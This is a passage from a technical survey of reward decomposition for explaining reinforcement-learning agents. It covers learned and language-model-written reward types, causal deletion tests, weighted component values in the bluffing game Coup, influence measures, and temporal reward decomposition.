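### Types learned from data

If only the total reward is available, a program can try to discover the types. Grimm and Singh train a neural network to divide each reward among a chosen number of types. They aim for a division in which the best policy for one type collects little of the others and no type is empty.

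The researchers tested this on a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner. With four types, the network gave each corner its own type. With two, it divided the grid into halves, so the number of types determined what a user could learn from them. Training sometimes failed, and in one case the network put all four corners into a single type. The researchers therefore ran the method four times and kept the split with the best score. In three Atari games, the learned types mostly corresponded to regions of the screen. A bar for such a type can show where the agent expects reward, but not what the reward is for.

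In *RD2* (2020), Lin, Yang and colleagues look at the information needed to predict each reward type. In their test game, an agent gains 2 points for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for running into a monster. The state consists of six coordinates, two each for the agent, the treasure and the monster. Predicting the treasure reward takes only the coordinates of the agent and the treasure. If each type is instead half of the total reward, predicting either one takes all six coordinates.

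RD2 trains its networks to minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{sum}}+\beta L_{\text{mini}}+\gamma L_{\text{div}}.$$

The first term, $L_{\text{sum}}$, is the squared difference between the real reward and the sum of the predicted types. The second, $L_{\text{mini}}$, is lower if each type uses less information about the state. The third, $L_{\text{div}}$, is lower if each type uses information that the others don't. Without $L_{\text{div}}$, the method could put the whole reward in one type and leave the other empty. That useless split needs only six coordinates, whereas the correct types need four each, or eight in total.

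RD2 found the treasure and monster rewards from the total reward alone. When the agent reached the treasure and hit the monster at the same time, the total was 0, and RD2 predicted 1.92 for one type and −1.84 for the other. Grimm and Singh's network cannot separate the rewards in this case, because it divides the total into shares, and every share of zero is zero. This matters for explanations because a total of zero doesn't show that the agent had both a gain and a loss.

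RD2 separated the rewards less cleanly in the Atari game Gopher, where the agent earns 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher. For two of the catches that Lin and colleagues show, RD2 assigned 0.21 and 0.24 to the type that otherwise predicted the reward for filling holes. A bar labelled "holes" would therefore include a good deal of reward for catching gophers.

The learned types don't come with names either. RD2 numbers its outputs, and a person has to work out what each means from examples and saliency maps. Swapping two outputs gives an equally good solution, so type 1 in one training run may be type 2 in the next. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also had to identify the learned types by hand when they used a similar objective to produce explanations in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*.

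Lu and colleagues also found that the learned types for ghosts and energy pills in Ms. Pac-Man often looked alike, probably because the player can eat ghosts only after eating a pill. They write that this dependence violates their assumption of additivity. The two rewards are still additive, but the dependence makes them hard to separate using data. Learned types are therefore better for suggesting to a developer how to split the reward than for labelling a user's chart.

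### Types written by a language model

A language model can supply the missing names. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, built a system of five language-model modules that answers questions about a trained agent. If a user asks what the agent expects to achieve, the system works as follows:

1. A module called the coder receives the Python code of the reward function and a description of the task. It identifies the meaningful parts, rewrites the function to return one number for each, and gives each part a short name.
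2. If the new code fails to run, another module, the debugger, reads the error message and advises the coder on how to fix it.
3. A simulator runs the agent forward from the current state, and the new function calculates the rewards of each type along the way.

This method doesn't require retraining the agent, but it does need a simulator. Kim and colleagues tested it on four connected water tanks, where the agent controls two pumps to keep the lower two tanks at set levels. The reward is

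$$r=-\big[100\,e_1^2+100\,e_2^2+\lVert\Delta u\rVert^2\big],$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors in the two water levels and $\Delta u$ is the change in the pumps' settings. The resulting chart had three types, one for each tank and one for control effort. This was an easy case, because the formula is already a sum of three terms. Other splits would have been just as correct. The coder could have combined the two tanks, or separated the control effort by pump, since $\lVert\Delta u\rVert^2$ is itself a sum of one square per pump.

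The published accuracy figures don't measure how well the reward was split into types. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 chose the right kind of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions. In a different task, the system wrote alternative control policies for ten requests, and Kim and colleagues found that the debugger reduced the number of failures. They describe the evaluator module as checking both rewards and policies, but its published prompt covers only policies.

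The coder's prompt doesn't require the parts to add up to the original reward. A rewritten function that left out the pump term would run without an error, and users might not notice the omission because the term is usually small. Running both functions on a few thousand recorded steps and comparing the totals could catch this, but a person would still have to check the parts' names.

### Rewards that are not sums

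*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) states that all these methods require the function combining the reward types to be linear. But MacGlashan and colleagues note that each type may itself be a non-linear function of the state, as the squared errors of the water tanks are.

A product of two quantities doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a drone's reward is the number of parcels it carries times the fraction that arrive intact. One route earns 10 × 0.9 = 9 and another earns 8 × 1 = 8, a gap of +1. If we start from the second route and change the number of parcels first, the number contributes +2 to the gap and the fraction contributes −1. If we change the fraction first, the number contributes +1.8 and the fraction −0.8. From the product alone, we have no reason to prefer either answer.

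A designer can resolve this by rewriting the reward as parcels carried minus parcels damaged, which gives +2 and −1. This split is legitimate, but it is again the designer's choice. Taking logarithms would also turn the product into a sum, but it would change the agent's goal. An agent that maximises the average reward chooses an even chance of 16 or 1 over a certain 8, while one that maximises the average logarithm chooses the certain 8.

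A single success signal, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, provides only one reward type, so the RDX has one entry, the Q gap. The designer could divide wins by how they happen, for example into quick and slow wins, but this wouldn't explain why a move makes winning more likely. Lu and colleagues leave rewards with a single source to future work because it is hard to give the learned parts nontrivial meanings.

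The reward may also come from a neural network. Language models, for example, are often trained with a reward model that scores each answer. *SAFER* (2025) describes one that splits its score into parts such as honesty and safety, but objects that these parts reveal little about how the network arrives at the score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model's preferences in plain language and tests how the scores change when answers are rewritten. Such descriptions could provide names for reward types, but they would also need numbers that add up to the score.

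### The cost of adding types

Adding a missing reward type can change the agent's behavior. If a chess program rewarded only for winning also received points for capturing pieces, its charts would have a bar for captures. But the program might start to chase pieces at the expense of winning, and the charts would then explain a program that plays differently from the original. The designer could avoid this by using the form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, but the RDX entry for captures would be zero once the program is well trained. The program could also predict captures without being rewarded for them. The user could see from these predictions what to expect, but captures would not be one of the terms that make up the Q-value.

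More types also make learning harder, even if the total reward stays the same. SAC keeps two estimates of each Q-value and uses the lower one to avoid excessive optimism. MacGlashan and colleagues first applied this rule to each type separately, and the resulting agent did significantly worse than ordinary SAC. The sum of the lowest component values can be lower than either total:

$$\sum_c\min_j Q_c^{(j)}\;\le\;\min_j\sum_c Q_c^{(j)},$$

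where $j$ is the number of the estimate. This is the mirror image of HRA's error, which comes from adding up the highest values. The researchers corrected it by taking all the component values from whichever estimate had the lower total. They also added a method that reduces conflicts between the types during training. With both changes, the agent slightly outperformed ordinary SAC across the eight tasks.

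### What makes a good split

Researchers have proposed several criteria beyond a correct sum:

| Criterion | Proposed by | Example of a split it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Each type means something to a person | Juozapaitis and colleagues | Numbered types without names |
| The agent can collect each type separately, and no type is empty | Grimm and Singh | The whole reward in one type |
| Each type depends on little information, some of it unique to that type | Lin and colleagues, for RD2 | Two equal halves of the total |
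| The parts of the state behind each type are sufficient to predict it, few in number and separate from those behind other types | Lu and colleagues | Two types that depend on all the same objects |

Only the first criterion concerns the reader. The others are easier for a program to measure, but they can rule out a useful split. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent that pursues ghosts also has to collect energy pills, so separate types for ghosts and pills do poorly on Grimm and Singh's criterion. Yet a user may well want to know whether the agent is going for a pill for the pill's small reward or for the ghosts it can eat afterwards.

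The van example also suggests keeping two quantities apart if a user might question the trade-off between them. This favours fine types, while coarse types give a shorter MSX. An interface can offer both, because merging types after training only requires adding their component values. Dividing a type requires separate reward records and new learning. Training with fine types and merging them for display is therefore safer, as long as users can open a merged bar and see what it contains. Otherwise, a developer could hide an awkward trade-off by merging the types involved, without changing the agent.

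## Whether a reward type caused the choice

Even with well-chosen reward types, a large entry in an RDX may not be the cause of the choice. Someone who sees +5 for the crash penalty will probably conclude that the car swerved because of that penalty. This conclusion rests on a short argument:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest sum of component values.
2. The component values are accurate.
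3. Therefore, the differences between two actions' component values are the agent's reasons for preferring one to the other.

### Testing the argument

The first premise is true of a greedy agent because the agent chooses by adding up the same numbers shown in the chart. It is false for exploratory moves. If an agent takes a random action 10% of the time during training, no component value explains those actions. The premise is also false if a separate network chooses the action, which is common for continuous actions such as steering angles.

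A greedy agent's component values are part of its decision, so changing one of them can change the action. Researchers fit other kinds of explanation to an agent after it has been trained. For example, *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) distils trained agents into simpler policies that people can interpret, but a simpler policy may choose the same actions as the original agent for different reasons.

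The second premise, that the estimates are accurate, matters less for identifying what caused the choice, because a wrong estimate affects the choice as much as a correct one. In CliffWorld, the HRA agent kept bumping into a wall because its estimate for gold was too high. Accuracy is necessary for the separate claim that the action will bring the rewards shown in the chart.

The step from the premises to the conclusion is harder to defend. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) points out that action selection depends only on differences between the actions' consequences, but not every difference is important. A difference of 0.001 enters the sum in the same way as one of 5, but few people would call the smaller one the reason for the choice.

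People who say that the crash penalty caused the swerve usually mean that the car would not have swerved without it. "Without it" can mean at least three things:

- The agent ignores the crash penalty for this one decision.
- The agent ignores the crash penalty at every step from now on.
- The agent trains again from the start, with no crash penalty in its reward.

These questions can have different answers. The three cases below are derived from the definitions and use invented examples, not results from a published study.

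### Deleting a type from one decision

Suppose an agent prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$, and the Q gap is $G>0$. If the agent ignores reward type $c$, the gap becomes

$$\sum_{k\neq c}\Delta_k=G-\Delta_c.$$

The preference therefore flips exactly when $\Delta_c>G$, and the two actions tie if $\Delta_c=G$. A type with $\Delta_c>G$ is decisive for the comparison. A disadvantage can never be decisive, since deleting it widens the gap.

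The second car preferred swerving to driving straight on by a Q gap of 3, to which progress contributed −2 and the crash penalty +5. The crash penalty was decisive because without it the gap would have been −2, and the car would have preferred driving straight on. We can measure how close the decision was by giving the crash penalty a weight of $w$, which makes the gap $5w-2$. The car would still swerve until the penalty had lost 60% of its weight.

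If there are more than two actions, a type can be decisive against one foil and not against another. Suppose the second car can also brake:

| | Progress | Crash penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 13 | −1 | 12 |
| Drive straight on | 15 | −6 | 9 |
| Brake | 11 | −0.5 | 10.5 |

Deleting the crash penalty makes the car drive straight on instead of swerving, and deleting progress makes it brake. Both reward types are therefore causes of the swerve, in the sense that deleting either one changes the action. The crash penalty explains why the car didn't drive straight on, and progress explains why it didn't brake.

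MSX⁺ contains every type that is decisive under the deletion test, but it may contain others too. Without a decisive type, the other advantages together are too small to outweigh the disadvantages, so every sufficient set must include that type. The delivery van's advantages were +5 for punctuality, +3 for the crash penalty and +1 for comfort, with a Q gap of 2.7, so punctuality and the crash penalty are both decisive. If comfort were +2.9 instead, the MSX would be the same, but the gap would be 4.6 and only punctuality would be decisive.

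### When no single type is decisive

Sometimes no type passes the test. Suppose the differences are +5, +5 and −1, so the Q gap is 9. Deleting either advantage leaves a gap of 4, and the agent makes the same choice. MSX⁺ contains just one of the two advantages, because 5 is enough to outweigh 1. A user could easily mistake that type for the cause.

It would be equally wrong to conclude that neither advantage contributed to the choice, since the agent would reverse its preference if it ignored both. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this kind of case in elections. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) discusses a candidate who wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, yet each vote counts as a cause under Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition.

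To distinguish the 11–0 election from a close one, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* introduced a degree of responsibility, $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the result depend on the factor. In the 11–0 election, five other votes would have to change before one voter could decide the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1.

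The same measure works for the two advantages of +5. Deleting one leaves a gap of 4 and makes the other decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. An interface could show this number beside the MSX, so users would know that either advantage was enough without the other.

The result also depends on how the designer split the reward. If the two advantages of +5 were merged into one type, that type would have a difference of +10 and would be decisive. If the second car's crash penalty were split into two equal types, each would have a difference of +2.5, less than the Q gap of 3, and neither would be decisive. Halpern accepts that a factor can be a cause in one model of a situation and not in another, and that people then have to argue about which model is better. So "the crash penalty was not decisive" is informative only if the reader knows how many types cover crashes.

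### Deleting a type at every step

If the agent ignores type $c$ at every step, it chooses each action by the sum of the remaining component values:

$$Q^{\pi}_{\neg c}(s,a)=\sum_{k\neq c}Q^{\pi}_k(s,a),\qquad \pi'(s)=\arg\max_a Q^{\pi}_{\neg c}(s,a).$$

If the component values are exact, $Q^{\pi}_{\neg c}$ is the old policy's Q-value for the remaining reward. Acting greedily on it is one step of policy improvement, a standard operation in reinforcement learning. If $V_{\neg c}$ is the expected return from the remaining types, the new policy $\pi'$ satisfies

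$$V^{\pi'}_{\neg c}(s)\ge V^{\pi}_{\neg c}(s)\quad\text{in every state } s.$$

To see why, suppose the agent uses the new rule for one step and then returns to the old policy. Its expected remaining reward is at least as high as before, because it took the action with the highest value. For the same reason, using the new rule for a second step can't lower the expected reward, and neither can using it for each later step.

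The guarantee doesn't limit how much of the deleted type the agent may lose. The new policy may also fall short of the best one for the remaining reward, because the values still assume that the agent will follow the old policy later. For example, a delivery drone earns fees, pays for expected damage and doesn't discount later rewards. It can deliver a nearby parcel or fly to a depot and deliver a parcel from there, either over some trees or along a road.

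| | Fee | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: nearby parcel | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| At the start: fly to the depot | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| At the depot: over the trees | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| At the depot: along the road | 4 | 0 | 4 |

From the depot, the trained drone would take the road, so flying there is worth 4. It delivers the nearby parcel instead. The three meanings of "without damage" lead to three different policies:

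| | Choice at the start | Choice at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Original drone | Nearby parcel | Along the road |
| Damage deleted from the first decision | Nearby parcel | Along the road |
| Damage deleted at every step | Nearby parcel | Over the trees |
| Drone trained without damage | Fly to the depot | Over the trees |

Deleting a type once leads to the same action in the state the user asks about as deleting it at every step, because the agent uses the same Q-values there. Only its later behaviour can differ. Retraining can change the first action too, because the drone then learns that it could earn 10 from the depot.

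The RDX for choosing the nearby parcel over the depot is +2 for fees and 0 for damage. It correctly shows that damage made no difference when the drone compared the two options. But the drone learned to avoid the trees because of the damage penalty, and if it had trained without the penalty, it would have flown to the depot. A developer who looked only at the RDX could remove the penalty, believing that this decision would stay the same.

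Conversely, a reward type can be decisive for the trained agent's decision even though an agent retrained without it would make the same choice. In the earlier two-step example, action A leads to a choice between gold worth 6 and treasure worth 5. Suppose action B leads to treasure worth 4. The agent takes A for the gold, and deleting gold from this decision makes it take B. But an agent trained without gold would still take A, for the treasure worth 5.

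### Changing a reward and planning again

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) represents the calculation of a policy as a causal model, in which rewards, transition probabilities and state values determine the agent's actions. To test whether a reward caused an action, the method changes the reward, follows the effects through the calculation and checks whether the action changes.

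In one example, a robot on a grid can reach four goals with rewards of 80, −50, −40 and 100, and its best action is to move left. Nashed and colleagues let each reward vary between −100 and 100. Only the first and third goals' rewards were causes of the action, with responsibility scores of 0.30 and 0.55. When changing one reward is enough to change the action, its score is the share of its possible values that would do so. The third goal's reward is negative, so it was probably a cause because a higher reward would have made another direction better. Deleting rewards that the robot expects to collect would not reveal this cause.

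In a second example, the robot earned 2 points for a repair instead of losing 1. The first goal's reward was then no longer a cause, because the robot planned to collect repair rewards repeatedly and would never reach that goal. Nashed and colleagues suggest that such a result can help identify a badly specified objective.

Nashed and colleagues' comparison of explanation methods lists the work of Juozapaitis and colleagues as not causal. This is fair as a judgment about how the reward shaped the policy, as the drone example shows, but too harsh for a single decision by a greedy agent, because the RDX and the Q gap give the exact result of deleting a reward type from that decision. The RDX also takes much less computation than Nashed and colleagues' method, which needs a model of the task. They acknowledge that very large problems may take too much computation to analyse.

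### Changing the weight on lying

Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, tested what happens when component values have different weights at decision time. Their agent takes the action

$$a^*_m(s)=\arg\max_a\sum_c m_c\,Q_c(s,a),$$

where $m_c$ is the weight of type $c$. A weight of 0 deletes the type, and a negative weight turns its reward into a penalty.

The agent played Coup, a bluffing card game. Each player's hidden cards permit certain actions, but players can lie about which cards they hold. A player caught lying by a challenge loses a card, as does a player who challenges a true claim. The last player with cards wins. The reward had four types: 10 points for winning, and 1 point each for a successful lie, a successful challenge and tricking an opponent into a mistaken challenge.

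Keane and colleagues trained an agent with a weight of 1 for winning and 0 for the other three types, but its network learned component values for all four. They then varied the weight for lying from −5 to 5 without further training, and the agent played 5,000 games at each weight. At a weight of 1, it lied up to 70% of the time. Higher weights made it lie more, and its win rate fell steadily. With negative weights, lying dropped almost to zero and the win rate hardly changed. In a second version with harder opponents, the agent won less often, but the pattern was similar.

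This is strong evidence that the component values affect behaviour, since the agent was otherwise the same. It doesn't show that the reward for lying caused the original agent's lies, because that reward had a weight of 0 in that agent. An agent with no reward for lying may still lie to win, and its component value for winning includes the wins it expects to gain by lying. Deleting a reward type removes one incentive for a behaviour, but other types can still encourage it. To discourage lying itself, Keane and colleagues gave the reward for lying a negative weight.

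The policy improvement argument also applies to changed weights. If the values are exact and the opponents play as before, the weighted total can't get worse. But the agent could have raised that total while giving up many wins to avoid lying, so the argument doesn't guarantee the almost unchanged win rate, which depends on the game of Coup. Keane and colleagues suggest that lying in Coup is advantageous in only a few situations, so the agent loses little by avoiding it. But rewarding lies pushes it to lie when the risk is high.

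Keane and colleagues prove that the weighted total converges when the agent uses a table, but the theorem doesn't cover reward types with a weight of 0 during training. Their experiment relied on one such type, lying, whose values came from a neural network. They also worked out which actions the agent would have taken with other weights in 5,000 recorded games. These results are harder to interpret because the text and the figure captions describe the comparison differently.

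### Measuring how far an action moves

A spacecraft that can set its engine to any thrust may change the setting only slightly when it ignores a reward type. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a reward type's influence by how much the action changes. They developed the measure for actor-critic agents, in which the critic estimates the Q-values of the actor's actions. They gave the critic a separate output for each reward type.

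They begin with an ideal measure and then simplify it twice:

$$\begin{aligned}
I^*_c(s)&=\lVert\pi^*(s)-\pi^*_{\neg c}(s)\rVert\\
I^{\text{step}}_c(s)&=\lVert\arg\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\arg\max_a Q^{\pi}_{\neg c}(s,a)\rVert\\
I_c(s)&=\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_a Q^{\pi}(s,\bar a)-\nabla_a Q^{\pi}_{\neg c}(s,\bar a)\rVert
\end{aligned}$$

The first line compares the best policy with the best policy for a reward without type $c$, which corresponds to retraining the agent without that type. The second removes the type from one decision. The third starts from the actor's current action $\bar a$ and compares the directions in which the critic would move it with and without the type, where $\lambda$ is a step size. MacGlashan and colleagues use the third version because finding the best action exactly is slow and sensitive to noise. To compare types, they divide each influence by the total for all types.

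These simplifications can change the answer. The drone example shows that the first two measures can disagree. The third measure has another weakness. Since $Q^{\pi}$ is the sum of the component values, the difference between the two gradients is just the gradient of $Q^{\pi}_c$, so the other types affect the measure only through the position of $\bar a$.

For example, suppose a steering angle $a$ has a component value of $-(a-1)^2$ for progress and $-9a^2$ for the crash penalty. The best angle is 0.1.

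| Deleted type | New best angle | Distance moved | Gradient at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Crash penalty | 1 | 0.9 | −1.8 |

Deleting the crash penalty moves the angle nine times as far as deleting the other type does, so the crash penalty dominates the decision. But the gradient measure gives each type an influence of 50%. It does this for any two types when the agent takes the best action and that action isn't at either end of its range, because the two gradients must then cancel out. With more types, the measure can distinguish between them, but it still can't show directly whether one type outweighs another.

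The measure does correctly assign little influence to reward types whose tall reward bars mislead users. In an illustration by MacGlashan and colleagues, one type has a large component value but little influence, because the value is almost the same whichever action the agent takes.

MacGlashan and colleagues also tracked influence through ten training runs in Lunar Lander. The crash penalty's influence was high at first and then declined, which suggests that the agent began by learning not to crash. The landing bonus had no meaningful effect early in training. The shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence throughout, which they interpret as possible overreliance on shaping. Juozapaitis and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with different agents and a different measure.

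In another task, a simulated robot walks on two legs over obstacles. In the run that MacGlashan and colleagues examined, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling, except at two points. At the first, the robot was in danger of falling into a pit. At the second, it could no longer move forward and apparently stood still to avoid falling over.

### Faults found with a split critic

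MacGlashan and colleagues used component values mainly to find out why agents learned badly. In Lunar Lander, they compared the predictions for each reward type with the rewards that followed. Most matched well, but the predicted landing bonus stayed flat after touchdown while the actual return kept rising. The simulator waits many steps before it gives the bonus, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the agent couldn't tell how many steps remained.

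With an added input that measures the time since the craft stopped moving, the typical prediction error over the last 25 steps fell from 5.61 to 1.05 in 200 successful landings, and the correlation between predictions and returns rose from 0.521 to 0.996. A single total would have made the problem harder to find, because the other predictions were accurate.

A second fault was that the component value for the crash penalty sometimes rose above zero, as the values for some penalties had in Juozapaitis and colleagues' HRA agent. The researchers limited the training targets to zero or less and added a loss for positive predictions. These changes made the values easier to interpret but didn't improve the agent's landings.

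These two repairs concerned the accuracy of the values, but in the walking task the researchers tested a causal hypothesis. Early in training, the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot often stood still. The researchers suspected that the penalty discouraged exploration, so they started its weight at 0.01 and raised it to almost 1 over a million training steps. Across ten trials, robots trained this way made more forward progress during the first 200,000 steps than robots with a constant penalty weight.

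This supports the hypothesis better than the influence chart alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. But it is evidence about how the penalty affected learning, not why a trained robot took a particular step. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that component values describe only the current policy and can't predict what the agent would do after training with different weights.

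### When the policy does not choose by Q-value

In an actor-critic agent, the trained actor chooses actions without using the critic, so deleting a reward type from the critic at decision time doesn't change the action. The split critic can still estimate how much of each reward type will follow an action, and during training it can show which types are pushing the actor towards or away from that action. But it can't show that the actor chose the action for those reasons. The Q-values are most closely connected to the actor's choices when the actor learns directly from them, as in MacGlashan and colleagues' method. They note that the connection is weaker when the policy learns from the returns it actually receives.

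The same caution applies to language models trained by policy gradients, which make tokens (pieces of text) more or less likely according to the reward for the whole answer. GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, has no critic to split. It compares the rewards of several answers to the same question. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that when GRPO adds several rewards together before comparing answers, different combinations can produce the same training signal. GDPO avoids this by normalising each reward separately. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward between subtasks according to grades that the model gives its own work. Both methods keep more information about which reward drove an update, but neither gives component values for the next token. PPO, an older method, does have a critic, but *TPPO* (Wang,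 Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it was no better than chance at predicting whether the next part of a solution would raise or lower the probability of success, with accuracy falling from 50.34% to 45.91% during training. *VinePPO* (2024) had already found that PPO's critic barely beat chance at ranking possible next steps. Splitting such a critic by reward type would give a value for each type, but the model doesn't choose its tokens by those values, and their total is already unreliable.

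## What a one-step explanation leaves out

Even when component values are accurate and decide the agent's choice, they don't show where the agent is heading, when the expected rewards would arrive, or which features of the state each estimate depends on. Each value averages over many possible futures and adds up rewards from many time steps, and a network computes it from the whole state. Researchers have proposed a remedy for each gap, but every remedy makes the agent or the explanation more complicated.

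### Where the agent is heading

Different routes can produce the same component values. Suppose a car's values for turning right are 14 for progress and −2 for the crash penalty. The −2 could come from a narrow bridge on one route or a busy junction on another. A passenger deciding whether to take the wheel would want to know which.

Rietz and colleagues (2022) examined this problem in a navigation task. Saulières lists their work among the combinations of reward decomposition with other methods. In the task, an agent moves around a square arena 12 metres wide, in steps of 25 centimetres north, south, east or west. It must visit two locations, one on the left and one on the right, in either order, and avoid an obstacle that mainly affects the way to the left. The agent receives two types of reward. The navigation reward is −10 per step, minus the distance to each location the agent has yet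 to visit. The obstacle penalty grows as the agent approaches the obstacle.

An ordinary drQ agent was first trained until its success rate reached 100%. At the centre of the arena, with both locations still to visit, its component values slightly favoured east over west, and the obstacle values were very small. The chart of these values is consistent with the agent driving all the way east, where the obstacle hardly matters, but also with it taking one step east and then turning back west.

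The researchers then changed one variable in the state, so that the right-hand location counted as already visited. The obstacle values became noticeably larger, although the agent was in the same place. The values depended on the agent's destination, which the chart didn't show. In a simulator, a user could let the agent continue and see where it goes. With a real robot, the user may find out too late to prevent an accident.

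The proposed remedy is a two-level agent. The upper level picks a goal from 121 points on a grid, and the lower level has about ten steps to reach it. The lower level learns with drQ and receives the goal as part of the state. Its navigation reward depends only on the distance to that goal. The user sees the goal on the map together with the component values.

Rietz and colleagues compared two states that differed only in the goal. In the first, the obstacle lay between the agent and its goal. The agent preferred to move south, and the RDX showed that this was to avoid the obstacle, not to get closer to the goal. In the second, the obstacle was not in the way, and the agent preferred to move east. South still had an advantage on the obstacle penalty, but its disadvantage on navigation was larger.

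The obstacle value for moving east was ten times as large in the first state as in the second, even though the step led to the same spot. A user who didn't know the goal might think this was an error. The difference makes sense when the map shows the goal, because the agent still has to get past the obstacle in the first state but not in the second.

This remedy shows what the agent is trying to reach. It is most useful when several routes are about equally good. In a task such as balancing a pole, the goal is obvious and stating it adds little. The cube-picking robot largely avoids the problem because each of its actions is a complete grasp.

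The main drawback is that someone has to design the two levels, the possible goals, and a reward for each level. The component values also now add up to the lower level's Q-value for reaching the current goal, rather than the expected reward for the whole task. The user learns why the agent moved south on the way to a goal, but not why it chose that goal. The upper level's reward could be split into types as well, but in this experiment it was a single number.

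The evidence is a qualitative, close reading of a few charts from one simple task. Rietz and colleagues did not test whether people understand or predict the agent better when they see its goal, and they call a user study the most important next step.

They also found that the lower level's obstacle values kept changing drastically long after the agent had reached a success rate of almost 100%. A small obstacle value could therefore mean that the agent has learned to keep its distance, or that it has not yet learned how large the penalty is. Stating the goal doesn't resolve this ambiguity, but freezing the policy and relearning its component values, as for tied actions, would help.

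### When the agent expects the reward

Discounting can lead an agent to choose one action over another solely because of when the rewards arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down to four coins worth 1 point each. Flying down collects one coin on each of the next four steps, while flying up reaches the chest on the fourth step. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.52 for flying down and 3.26 for flying up.

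If coins and treasure were separate reward types, the RDX for flying down would be +3.52 for coins and −3.26 for treasure. This is correct, but a user might conclude that there is more to collect below. Both routes earn 4 points, and the drone flies down only because it reaches the coins sooner.

Towers and colleagues' method, Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD), splits the Q-value by time step instead of by type. For each action, the network returns a list of $N+1$ numbers that add up to the Q-value:

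$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\gamma^{i}R(s_i,a_i)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}R(s_i,a_i)\Big],\qquad s_0=s,\;a_0=a.$$

The first $N$ numbers are the expected discounted rewards at each of the next $N$ steps. The last number covers all later steps. For the drone, the rewards at successive steps are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 if it flies down, and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 if it flies up.

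The learning rule resembles drQ and uses the same next action for every entry. After each step, the agent discounts the list of predictions for that action and moves every entry back one place, because a reward three steps after the next state is four steps after the present one. The reward just received becomes the first entry, and the last two entries merge.

Towers and colleagues also tried training the network only on the sum of the list, but the individual entries did not converge to the right values. As with component values, the entries can be wrong even when their sum is right.

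They tested TRD on three Atari games. Rather than train new agents from scratch, they used existing ones as teachers for agents with the longer output. With $N=25$, the retrained agents scored slightly higher than their teachers:

| | Original agent | Retrained with TRD |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

These figures come from one training run per game, so they are better evidence that TRD does little harm than that it improves play. In further tests with three runs per setting, the length of the list did not significantly affect the scores. The training method, including the teacher, processed about 10% fewer steps per second than ordinary training.

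Towers and colleagues used $N=40$ for their explanations. In one Space Invaders scene, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps. The first two appeared as sharp peaks, while later ones were spread over several steps because their timing was less certain. Each reward counts as 1 in this setting, so an expected reward of 0.9, before discounting, means a 90% chance of receiving it. This interpretation doesn't hold if rewards differ in size, because a small, certain reward and a large, unlikely one can have the same expected value.

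TRD can also compare two actions. In the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers subtracted the predicted rewards for doing nothing from those for firing, step by step. The difference was positive early on, negative soon afterwards and almost zero after that. They inferred that an agent that doesn't fire now will probably fire a moment later. The gap in Q-values alone would show that firing was slightly better, but not that waiting mainly delays the reward.

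These agents had a discount factor of 0.99. If an agent earned the same reward at every step, the first 40 one-step entries in the list would contain only 33% of the Q-value, and the final entry would contain the other 67%. Towers and colleagues allow each entry to cover several steps, so the list can cover more steps without getting longer. Forty entries of ten steps each would leave less than 2% for the final entry, but the user would no longer see the exact step at which a reward is expected.

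TRD shows when the agent expects its reward. Towers and colleagues demonstrate it on scenes from games but do not test whether it helps people.

### Splitting by type and time together

TRD shows when a reward is due but not what it is for, and component values do the opposite. Towers and colleagues suggest combining the two in future work. If $R^{\pi}_{c,i}(s,a)$ is the reward of type $c$ that the agent expects $i$ steps after taking action $a$, the Q-value becomes a double sum:

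$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}R^{\pi}_{c,i}(s,a).$$

Adding up the time steps for one type gives its component value. Adding up the types for one time step gives an entry in the TRD list. For the drone, the differences between flying down and flying up are as follows, with sums calculated before rounding:

| Down minus up | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
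| Coins | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.86 | +0.81 | +3.52 |
| Treasure | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.26 | −3.26 |
| Sum | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.86 | −2.44 | +0.27 |

The last column is the RDX, and the last row compares the two TRD lists. From the full table, a user can see that the drone gives up one late treasure for a series of earlier coins.

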